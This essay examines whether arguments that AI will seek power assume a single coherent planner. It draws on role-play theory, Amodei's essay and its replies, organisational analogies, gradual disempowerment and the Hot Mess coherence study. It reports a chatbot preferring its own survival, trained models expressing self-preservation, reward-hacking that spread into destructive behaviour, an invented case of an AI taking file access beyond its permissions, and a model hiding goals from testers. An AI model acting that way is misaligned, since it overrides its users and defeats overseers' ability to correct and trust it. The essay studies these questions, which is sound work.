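Language models may lack a single goal for a different reason. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses *base models*, which are trained only to predict the next word of human text. A developer can turn one into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's message. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes some of its dialogue. The model then plays the assistant's part, because that is the most plausible way to continue the script.

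Shanahan and his co-authors compare a chatbot's role-play to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the model never settles on one and only makes each answer fit the ones before. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the model will name one that fits all its answers, but it may name a different one if the guesser regenerates the reply. Shanahan and his co-authors think the model's characters work the same way. Many characters are compatible with the start of a conversation, and each exchange rules some of them out. In their view, no hidden player with its own agenda chooses among them.

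This account explains some alarming behavior without assuming a unified planner. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The model had learned from text full of people who talk about themselves and don't want to die, so a character that talks like a person may also talk about survival. The character might try to protect the servers, the process that serves all current users, a single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later, depending on its idea of itself.

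Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. If a model can send emails and use a bank account, a character it plays can do real damage, and a person who loses money to it is no better off because the model was only playing a part. The premise of the power-seeking argument could therefore hold for a character even when it is false of the model. A character that chose its actions by how well they served a goal would have the usual reasons to gain power for as long as the model kept playing it.

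It is less clear how well the account fits current assistants, which developers train much further. Shanahan and colleagues say that this training may start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters. They also cite experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Researchers could test whether an aim belongs to the model or to a character by giving one model many roles. If it worked towards the same unrequested outcome in all of them, the aim would seem to belong to the model.

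### Amodei on the single narrow goal

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the usual argument that AI will seek power as a prediction about training. According to this argument, a model trains on many different tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the model learns either to seek power in general or to reason about each task in a way that leads to power. Amodei objects that the argument rests on hidden assumptions. He discusses one of them, that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner, judging actions only by their results.

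According to Amodei, Anthropic's research shows that models inherit a vast range of human-like motives, or personas, from the human writing they first learn from. Later training is thought to select one or more of these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

Amodei's objection is stronger against Omohundro's chess robot, which derives its methods from its goal, than against Amodei's own version of the power-seeking argument. If gaining power earned reward in thousands of training tasks, a model could acquire a habit of seeking it, and on the bundle view, training produces habits of this kind. The argument would then require power-seeking to be common and successful in training, but wouldn't require the model to have a single goal. Amodei also has a commercial interest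 in how dangerous people think AI is. His essay mentions the research on personas in one sentence and doesn't describe the experiments.

He still accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic position, in which models develop many strange behaviors, some of which will be focused and persistent, and some destructive. A model might come to believe that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or it might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Neither model would be seeking power for the reasons given in the classic argument, but a very capable one could do enormous harm. This version is easier to defend because it predicts only that something may go wrong, whereas the classic argument also predicts what will go wrong.

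### Replies to Amodei

In his newsletter reply *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a clear strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers gave the imaginary superintelligence a single goal only because that is easier to explain. A system that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way, because it would add up the value of everything it wanted and choose the action with the highest total.

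A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* thought the accusation was false. Suppose an AI values several simple things but gets less and less out of each additional unit, at different rates. It will end up using nearly all its resources for whichever thing satisfies it most slowly, so it will still look obsessed with one goal. For example, suppose an AI with a million units of matter makes *x* units of paperclips and *y* units of staples, and values the result at

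(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) + (1 − 1/(1 + *y*))

Each part can reach at most 1, but the paperclip part gets there with far fewer units. The best division is about 28 units of paperclips and 999,972 of staples. If the AI cared a thousand times more about paperclips, it would make only about seven more units. The commenter concluded that Amodei correctly attributed the single goal to his opponents but was wrong to call it a hidden assumption, because they had argued for it carefully.

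Both replies show that the number of goals matters little for an AI that adds its values into one total and maximises it, but such an AI is already a unified planner. A disposition bundle has no fixed total. Its tendency to make paperclips may be strong in one conversation and absent in the next, and how it resolves a conflict may depend on the wording of a request. Amodei's phrase combines the question of how many things a system wants ("single" and "narrow") with the question of whether one ranking governs its choices ("coherent"). Yudkowsky answers the first question and assumes that the answer to the second is yes.

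On coherence, Mowshowitz argues that power is useful even to a system that doesn't judge actions by their results. He says a system that tried to be virtuous would conclude that it should grow more powerful, and so would one that followed strict rules, as far as those rules allowed. This seems hasty, since humility and respect for other people's authority are also virtues, and the rules might forbid gaining power.

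He also expects the complexity to disappear. He sees a complicated psychology as a way of coping with limitations, and thinks that as the limitations go, a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over it" and act more or less optimally. He says the same happens to people who become very good at something. This comparison supports a narrower conclusion than he needs. A chess grandmaster's moves are closer to the best ones than a beginner's, but the grandmaster's friendships and eating habits may be as inconsistent as anyone's. If he is right about AI, the choices of more capable models should fit a single ranking better, including choices that training never rewarded. If such choices stayed just as varied while capability rose, that would be evidence against his prediction.

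### Human motives from human writing

Critics first accused defenders of the power-seeking argument of imagining machines as people. Amodei objects to nearly the opposite, that they imagine something much simpler than a person, while real models have human-like motives. Some comparisons between AI and people now have evidence behind them, which complicates the charge of anthropomorphism.

That evidence comes from training on human writing. To predict what a frightened or jealous character will do next, a model has to capture how frightened and jealous people behave, and it can then behave that way itself. AI could therefore acquire something like a survival instinct even though, as LeCun pointed out, it never evolved. Evolution gave people a fear of death, people wrote about it, and models learned from that writing. Drexler concedes that AI could acquire such an instinct this way.

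None of this fixes the older argument, which Omohundro and Bostrom meant to hold for any capable agent, including one that only counts grains of sand and has never learned from human text. If they modeled that agent on unified human planners without good reason, the later success of language models doesn't justify the choice. That success supports a separate argument, which covers only systems that learn from people and only the traits they would pick up that way.

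It is uncertain which dispositions a model would pick up from human writing. Most people never try to rule anyone, so a faithful copy of an average person would be fairly reassuring. But human writing isn't a fair sample of human conduct. It contains far more murderers and conquerors than ordinary life does, and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Amodei worries that a model could learn its part from these stories, as do Shanahan and colleagues. It would then be copying what people have imagined about AI, which may have little to do with how people behave. Amodei adds that a model could simply have a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Such a model would seek power as a final goal, not because of instrumental convergence.

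Amodei's best evidence for personas comes from an experiment at Anthropic. The company told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards it also behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei writes that it had decided it must be a "bad person". Anthropic then told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training tasks. He reports that this solved the problem. He says the experiment used real production training environments, but he doesn't say in the essay how often the bad behavior occurred.

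The effect of rewarding cheating seems to have depended on what kind of character would cheat under the instructions given. If training only strengthened separate habits, the reward should have produced more cheating and little else, whatever the instructions said. Amodei mentions a hypothesis that would explain this, which Anthropic is trying to test. It holds that the mechanisms behind Claude's behavior first developed to simulate characters in text, so the model tends to behave as a consistent character, even a bad one. The result supports the persona account over the view that a model is a bundle of unconnected habits. A persona links many dispositions, which makes a model more unified than shard theory alone would suggest.

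Researchers could test whether AI systems' resistance to correction comes from human writing. They could train two similar models, one with stories about rebellious AI and one without, and compare how often each resists. If there were no difference, those stories would not be the cause. If systems trained only in simulated worlds, with no human text, protected themselves just as often, imitation would not be needed to explain the behavior.

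### Whether a bundle is safer

A bundle of dispositions may be safer in one respect, because its values may not need to be exactly right. A common worry is that a slightly wrong goal becomes disastrous when a powerful AI searches for the plan that satisfies it best, since that plan may exploit the flaw in the goal. Turner answers that in shard theory, values guide the search rather than being what it tries to maximize. Someone who likes candy doesn't look for whatever would stimulate that liking most. Many ordinary plans lead to plenty of candy, so the liking can work well without being perfect in every situation. This is reassuring as long as the AI settles for ordinary plans.

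How a bundle resolves conflicts between its dispositions matters at least as much. For example, an AI halfway through a task might be able to give itself access to files it isn't supposed to use. The scores below are invented.

| Tendency | Support for taking the access |
|---|---|
| Finish the task | +2 |
| Find things out | +1 |
| Please the user | +1 |
| Stay within permissions | −3 |

If the total of the tendencies' bids decides, the AI takes the access by a margin of 1. If each tendency can veto a plan, like the members of Wentworth's pizza committee, the AI leaves the files alone. If the files look so ordinary that they don't trigger the fourth tendency, the AI takes the access under either rule. The first three tendencies might favor different actions in almost every other case, but they all favor access to more files. Instrumental convergence can thus operate inside a bundle, because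 many different dispositions may favor gaining power even if they have little else in common.

Permanently disempowering humanity would take many decisions that all served one plan, and a bundle of dispositions might not manage that. But Amodei points out that models are becoming more coherent over long tasks, because long tasks require coherence.

Context-dependence also makes a bundle hard to test, since a dangerous tendency may stay inactive until something outside the laboratory triggers it. The same trigger might then reach thousands of copies at once. Carlsmith's discussion of AIs that go rogue without coordinating leaves open why so many would do so at the same time. One possible answer is that they share a disposition and encounter the same trigger, such as a news item that all the copies read on the same day. Amodei makes the related point that rival companies use similar training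 methods and perhaps only a few underlying models, so their systems may fail in similar ways and do little to keep one another in check.

### How a bundle might become more like a planner

A bundle of dispositions may become more unified over time. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how an agent can come to treat its various values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, some people who become utilitarians start with ordinary moral feelings about honesty, loyalty and cruelty, and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which they think explains their other values. Ngo compares this to physicists finding that Newton's laws are a special case of Einstein's.

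Ngo expects an early general AI to have a mixture of values. Users will approve of some, such as obedience and honesty. Others, such as curiosity and a liking for more tools, will be welcome only in some contexts, and a few, such as stockpiling resources, will exist because people rewarded them by mistake. He thinks the AI would behave acceptably at first, because seizing power would conflict with too many of its values. The danger comes if it systematises them. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling could all turn into "gaining power over the world". Obedience and human morality could instead turn into doing what people would have wanted on reflection, which would be a good result. Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect which was happening. A new situation might also trigger the process late, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning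 the election.

He describes two forces that work against this. One is *conservatism*, the tendency to keep the values an agent already has. He expects early general AI to be more conservative than people, because its larger networks have less need to simplify. The other is *concretisation*, in which values become narrower. An AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money after further training in which money was the only resource. An AI can also leave conflicts between its values unresolved and follow whichever value is stronger at the moment, as people do with their taste in food.

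Efforts to become consistent can also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences remain circular.

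Ngo gave no example of an AI system that had systematized its values, and his account is a hypothesis about future systems. To test it, researchers could ask a model at several stages of training what principles guide its choices, then check how well those principles predict what it does in unfamiliar cases. The account would gain support if fewer, broader principles predicted more of the model's behavior as training went on, and lose support if its values stayed separate or grew narrower. Stating a broad principle wouldn't be enough, since people also profess principles that have little effect on what they do.

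Developers may deliberately train a bundle of dispositions into a coherent character. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that describes a particular ethical character, and Amodei says that the company works at the level of identity and values because this is more likely to produce a "coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology". If it succeeds, Claude's values will be stable across contexts and across millions of copies. Amodei criticises the classic argument for assuming coherence, yet his own company is trying to create it. The term "bundle" therefore describes what developers start with better than what they are trying to build. The attempt may well be sensible, because a reliably good character would be safer than a mixture of good and bad tendencies, but any flaw in that character would also appear consistently.

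## How companies, bureaucracies and states gain power without being unified

An AI made of conflicting tendencies might still gather resources if most of those tendencies favour having more. Human organisations are an older and much better documented case. Many ministries and companies have become very powerful even though their members disagree with one another, and their history shows several ways this can happen without a single decision-maker.

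### The state as a chess player

People usually explain the Soviet Union's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 by looking for a purpose that would make it sensible. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) calls this kind of explanation the rational policy model. It applies the idea of a unified planner to states by treating a country as one decision-maker with one set of goals, which Allison compares to a single utility function. He thinks the model is useful for many purposes but obscures a good deal.

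He imagines someone who watches chess games on a screen and can't see who moves the pieces. The observer would assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, though, the moves might suggest that separate organisations control different pieces and move them by fixed routines, or that several players who want different things bargain over each move. For example, a rook's move might help lose a knight on its own side, with no gain to that side, because the move makes the rook the main guardian of that part of the board.

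Allison finds both patterns in the American government during the crisis. On October 4, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where some analysts suspected there were missiles, but the flight that found them didn't take place until October 14. During part of the delay, the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. That argument was part of an old dispute about who controlled U-2 intelligence, and Allison remarks that "vigorous organizations are imperialistic". The two agencies were competing with each other for power, which put the country at some risk.

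He also writes that the Air Force tried hardest to avoid any year without an increase in its money, staff and pilots, any fall in its share of the military budget, and any intrusion by the other services on its work. Officers could agree on all of this without agreeing on US foreign policy.

Divisions within a government can also leave a state with less power than outsiders expect. In the 1950s, analysts who treated the Soviet Union as a single planner predicted that it would build a large bomber fleet, but it never did. Allison suggests this was partly because no organisation in the Soviet military had the job of expanding such a fleet.

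*Rethinking Allison's Models* concludes that all three of his models need substantial reformulation, and Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis still fails to explain it. Allison's 1968 account is also partly guesswork, as he admits about his version of the naval blockade. But these criticisms mostly concern how well the models explain foreign policy. The claim that government departments try to protect and enlarge their budgets is much less controversial.

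### When a group counts as an agent

A divided organisation might still be an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some companies, churches and states are agents. The alternative, according to LSE's *Now available* (2011), which announced their book *Group Agency*, is that such organisations are only collections of people that "give a misleading impression of unity".

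In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent has something that works like beliefs about how things are, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. A *group agent* is an organisation that meets all three conditions. Firms and states can qualify, but the pedestrians on a street don't, and neither do workers on strike, because each striker acts as an individual. List's main argument is that social scientists can't explain what some organisations do without attributing goals to them, which is a provisional reason to believe the goals are real. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested utility maximiser better than any human does.

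List would call an organisation an agent even if its members fought constantly over its direction, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only in terms of goals. The organisation does need some way of turning its members' separate views into a consistent set.

Suppose a company will build a second factory only if demand will rise and the bank will lend it the money. Its three directors disagree about these conditions.

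| | Demand will rise | The bank will lend | Build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for building and a majority votes against building. List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can meet all four of the conditions listed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Group Agency*. The procedure must work for any consistent views the members hold, produce complete and consistent group views, count all members equally, and decide every issue by the same rule. Any three of these are possible together. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last, for example by letting the directors vote on the two reasons and then deducing the decision from the results. The company then builds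 the factory, although two of its three directors were against it. So an organisation can expand, for consistent reasons, when most of the people running it think it shouldn't.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that there are no group agents, and that ordinary remarks about what a company wants don't imply that there are, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *From Individual to Collective Intentionality*. Whether he is right matters less for power-seeking than it might seem, because strikers can win higher pay and more say over their work even though they don't form an agent on List's own account.

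### Three factions and one budget

An organisation can also want more resources even when it can't decide what to do with them. For example, a public research agency run by three equal factions might want more funding even though the factions can't agree on which of three projects to fund.

| | First choice (worth 4) | Second choice (worth 2) | Last choice (worth −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction A | X | Y | Z |
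| Faction B | Y | Z | X |
| Faction C | Z | X | Y |

Each faction's last choice has a negative value because that project would take staff away from the faction's own work. Two of the three factions prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them, and the outcome depends on who sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, Z wins. X wins if the chair starts with Y against Z, and Y wins if the chair starts with Z against X.

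The agency can't afford any of the projects yet, and someone proposes asking the government for a larger budget. Nobody knows who will chair the later meeting, so each faction gives the three projects equal chances. The larger budget is then worth (4 + 2 − 1)/3, or about 1.67, to each faction, and all three vote for it. The agency now seeks resources, as the usefulness claim would lead one to expect, though it has no settled purpose for the money. It does so because its factions all need resources, whereas Omohundro's chess robot does so because of a single goal. In subagent models such as Wentworth's pizza committee, something similar could happen inside a single system.

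Suppose faction A learns that B and C will control the money together. They will probably choose Z, the only project that neither of them ranks last. But Z is A's last choice, so the larger budget is now worth −1 to A, and A votes against it. If A instead thinks its rivals will take control with probability *q*, the budget's expected value to A is 1.67 × (1 − *q*) − *q*, and A withdraws its support once *q* rises above five-eighths. If the request needs everyone's consent, it fails. If a majority is enough, B and C can still win the money, but A is now working against the organisation's growth.

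The Air Force reacted rather like faction A to President Kennedy's first budget, which gave it about 4% more money but a smaller share of military spending. Allison reports that its protests puzzled many civilians in the Defense Department. The protests make sense if the Air Force cared about its position relative to the Army and Navy as well as about how much money it got.

Poland-Lithuania was once among the largest states in Europe. By the eighteenth century, a single member of its parliament could block any measure, and many nobles opposed a stronger army because they feared the king would use it against them. The state stayed weak, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided all of its territory among themselves. The nobles' fear of who would control the army was a major cause of the collapse, though historians give other reasons too.

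### Officials who gain from growth

Officials who ask for a larger budget may benefit from it even when it serves no project. The American economist William Niskanen argued this in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his account, an official cares about things such as salary, reputation, power and the ability to hand out jobs. Most of these increase with the bureau's budget, so its head tries to make the budget as large as possible.

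The bureau can often get its way because it is the only supplier of its service and knows its costs better than the politicians who pay for it. The following invented figures, in millions of dollars, are for a bureau that supplies teams of food inspectors.

| Teams | Value to the politicians | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

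The politicians would do best with two teams. But the bureau offers them four teams for $24 million or none, and they have no reason to prefer none. The bureau ends up twice as large as it should be, although no official set out to make the state more powerful.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, replied to Niskanen in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials often gain little from a larger budget. Much of the money goes straight to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies, and an official who fights for an increase bears the strain alone but shares the benefit with the whole bureau. Dunleavy thinks senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small office close to ministers, so they try to pass routine work to others. He calls this *bureau-shaping*. From 1988, Britain moved much of its routine government work into separate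 agencies. This fits Dunleavy's theory better than Niskanen's, although ministers had their own reasons for the reform.

Evidence on Niskanen's theory is mixed. A 1991 collection of studies edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion contained stronger evidence that officials ask for larger budgets than that they benefit personally from them. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of an American federal agency made little difference to its employees' salaries. Niskanen later argued that officials try to maximise not the total budget but the *discretionary* budget, the part left after the bureau has paid the minimum cost of its work. Officials' incentives therefore explain some growth, but they can also favour a smaller organisation.

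These incentives can even lead to conquest. In 1784, the British Parliament declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes, honour and policy. The East India Company's directors in London also disliked wars, which were expensive. Yet Richard Wellesley, the company's governor-general from 1798, conquered one Indian state after another despite their objections. The directors eventually got rid of him, but the company kept most of the territory. Neither the company's owners nor the government that licensed it had planned to rule India. The company's men in India had reasons to expand, London was months away by ship, and nobody wanted to give back what they had won.

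### Growth through survival

Organisations can also look like power-seekers because those that didn't act that way have disappeared. The economist Armen Alchian explained how this could happen among firms in a 1950 paper, "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory". He argued that business owners can't know which decision will maximise profit, but the firms that happen to make a profit survive and the rest close. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving, though none of them planned it.

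Alchian's argument is about profit, not growth. A small firm can stay profitable for decades without growing, and expanding too fast can bankrupt a large one. Selection favours growing firms only where size brings an advantage, such as lower costs or the ability to outlast a price war.

Size mattered more in the competition among European states. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers created much of the modern state as a by-product of trying to win wars. They had to pay soldiers, so they built offices to count people, collect taxes and borrow money. States that failed to do this risked losing their territory to states that succeeded. In earlier work, Tilly counted roughly 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

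None of the rulers planned a continent of large states with permanent tax offices, though they did make plans and many badly wanted power. Even a ruler who didn't want to conquer anyone needed an army if his neighbours had one. As with ant colonies, selection explains much of the result. Selection could also shape AI systems if people kept and copied the ones that brought in the most money, whatever those systems were trying to do.

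### What holds organisations back

Most organisations never become powerful, so looking only at those that do is misleading. About half of new American businesses close within roughly five years, and nearly nine in ten American firms with employees have fewer than twenty. States also fail. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, and the Soviet Union, which had one of the largest armies in history, became fifteen countries in 1991. The three mechanisms therefore support a modest form of the pursuit claim, that many organisations try to get more resources. They don't show that an organisation will usually succeed, or that it will keep trying without limit.

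Employees are part of what stops these organisations from gaining more power. They leave, leak documents, refuse orders or quietly do something else. President Roosevelt compared changing the Navy to punching a feather bed until he was exhausted, then finding it just as it was before. A leader who struggles to direct an organisation would also struggle to use it to seize power secretly, because the plan would depend on many people who could expose it.

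Outside pressure matters at least as much. Rivals, courts, unions and voters can limit what a company does, and its managers and employees have to live in the society they might damage. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld an order that broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. Whether the same limits would hold for AI depends on how much AI systems rely on people and how hard it is for those systems to work together.

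### Corporations as a test of the AI argument

Grace tests the argument that AI threatens humanity by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". In her version, corporations will probably have goals because goal-directed behavior is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that people would want, and one that cared only about revenue might do well for a while, then use its influence in ways that blatantly harmed society. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future away from humanity.

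Grace accepts that corporations seek power and that this causes real problems. But people don't generally think corporations will destroy humanity, so an argument that implies they will proves too much. She expects defenders to answer that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She says any of these answers could be right, but the AI argument then has to include the difference between AI and corporations. Anyone who answers that corporations are too incoherent makes coherence a premise of the argument, and critics of the unified planner have been asking for that premise to be stated openly.

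The usual reply is that AI copies could coordinate far better than a firm's employees. Employees' interests often conflict, more so as a firm grows, and large conspiracies tend to leak. A thousand copies of an AI could have the same goals and exchange information much faster than people can. They might keep a secret that a thousand employees couldn't, and making another thousand copies would be far quicker than hiring and training people.

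This reply is convincing about speed and numbers but less so about motives. Copies that work for users with opposed interests might not cooperate, and a copy that expects another copy to control whatever they gain together is in the same position as faction A. The reply holds only if the copies share a goal beyond their separate tasks. Groups of AI agents acted together in 2026, but working together on one task doesn't show that they share such a goal.

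Grace's comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because a corporation did take over most of India. It ruled there until 1858 and gave the people it governed very little say. The company managed this even though it was not coherent and depended on British and Indian soldiers who could have refused to fight. Humanity as a whole was never at risk, but this is partly because other states and companies were powerful too. If corporations have remained under control mainly because they depend on people, their record is weak evidence about organisations that no longer do.

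### Losing influence without an adversary

That dependence is central to a scenario in which no AI needs to seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents.

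Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people to work and then compete to sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. The paper draws on Tilly, who argued that states had to offer citizens more rights and services because they relied on them for money and military service. It contrasts such states with *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

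AI could end this dependence through a series of reasonable decisions, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat a rival that waits for human approval. Governments that automate their armies and administration may gain a similar advantage over those that don't. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the change come sooner. People might at first grow richer while losing influence. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, until even necessities became too expensive.

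People could resist, but Kulveit and colleagues think each remedy could create a new weakness. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government for money, but it no longer depends on their work or taxes. The companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

This scenario isn't anthropomorphic, because it has no unified planner and doesn't give AI human motives. But it doesn't support the claim that AI will pursue power, because AI gains control mostly when people hand it over. The scenario assumes instead that AI can replace people in nearly every kind of work, that those who let it do so gain a competitive advantage, and that people won't stop the process in time.

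Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the last of these. He objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He also argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives. This could happen because people act on what they expect. For example, if enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

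His criticism is partly unfair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses strikes, protests and regulation, and explains how AI could weaken them. But it says much less about people who resist early, while employers and governments still need them. Resistance would be most effective then, though the warning signs might be faint. Kulveit and colleagues use a simple illustrative model in which wages rise early in the transition and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. They therefore propose tracking AI's own share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which could reveal a loss of influence while wages were still rising.

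## How consistent trained models are

Grace's comparison between AI systems and corporations depends partly on which is more coherent. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked people to rank them by coherence.

### A ranking of animals, companies and machines

Sohl-Dickstein thought that arguments about misaligned AI usually rely on an unstated assumption that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue its goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He proposed instead, in his *hot mess theory*, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

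Fourteen scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both helped him test it. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. The AI models were also ranked far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

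The six people who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another, perhaps because the instructions described it in three ways: how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". An entity can fit one of these descriptions but not another. A woman who runs a bakery, raises two children and plays in an orchestra has no single simple goal, but she may not undermine herself at all. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may underestimate how coherent clever creatures are because their behavior is harder to understand. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but act for reasons that we fail to see.

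He calls the survey a pilot, and its result isn't very reassuring even if it is right. He suggests an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 50%, effectiveness still rises from 9 to 50.

### The same mistake ten times, or scattered mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later helped replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is the spread of its answers around that average:

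error = bias² + variance

*Error incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose three models each answer a multiple-choice question ten times, and the correct answer is A. The table uses the Brier score, one of the study's error measures. Each wrong answer scores 2 and each right answer scores 0.

| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
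|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first model fails in the way that Hägele and colleagues associate with a misaligned goal, and the second fails more like a hot mess. The third model is by far the most reliable but has the highest error incoherence, because the measure depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. A consistent mistake can also come from a false belief rather than an unwanted goal. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time.

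### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All date from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes, for example to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

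In every setting, error incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The study therefore split the answers to each science question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. It split software repairs the same way by number of actions. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

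Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and, for every commercial model except Sonnet 4, made errors slightly more consistent. Averaging many answers to the same question improved consistency much more, because variance falls in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where the program was heading before they could follow it reliably.

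Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. If training rewards the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more reliably, and bias could come to dominate its errors. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so we can infer little from the results about systems that training has rewarded for cheating, one of the cases that most worries people.

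### Criticisms of the Hot Mess study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model is incoherent in the technical sense because nearly all of its error is variance, yet it almost never errs, so it could pursue a goal very effectively. One of the researchers answered that this would still be a good situation, because any goal the model pursued against its training would vary between runs and over time. That follows only if the goal affects the answers that the researchers measure. A model that hid an unwanted goal during testing could show very little bias until it had a chance to act on it.

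Random variation can also be part of a good strategy. A poker player who always bluffed with the same hands would be easy to beat, so a good player varies her choices on purpose. A study that compared repeated hands could count this as variance, even though she was trying to win every time.

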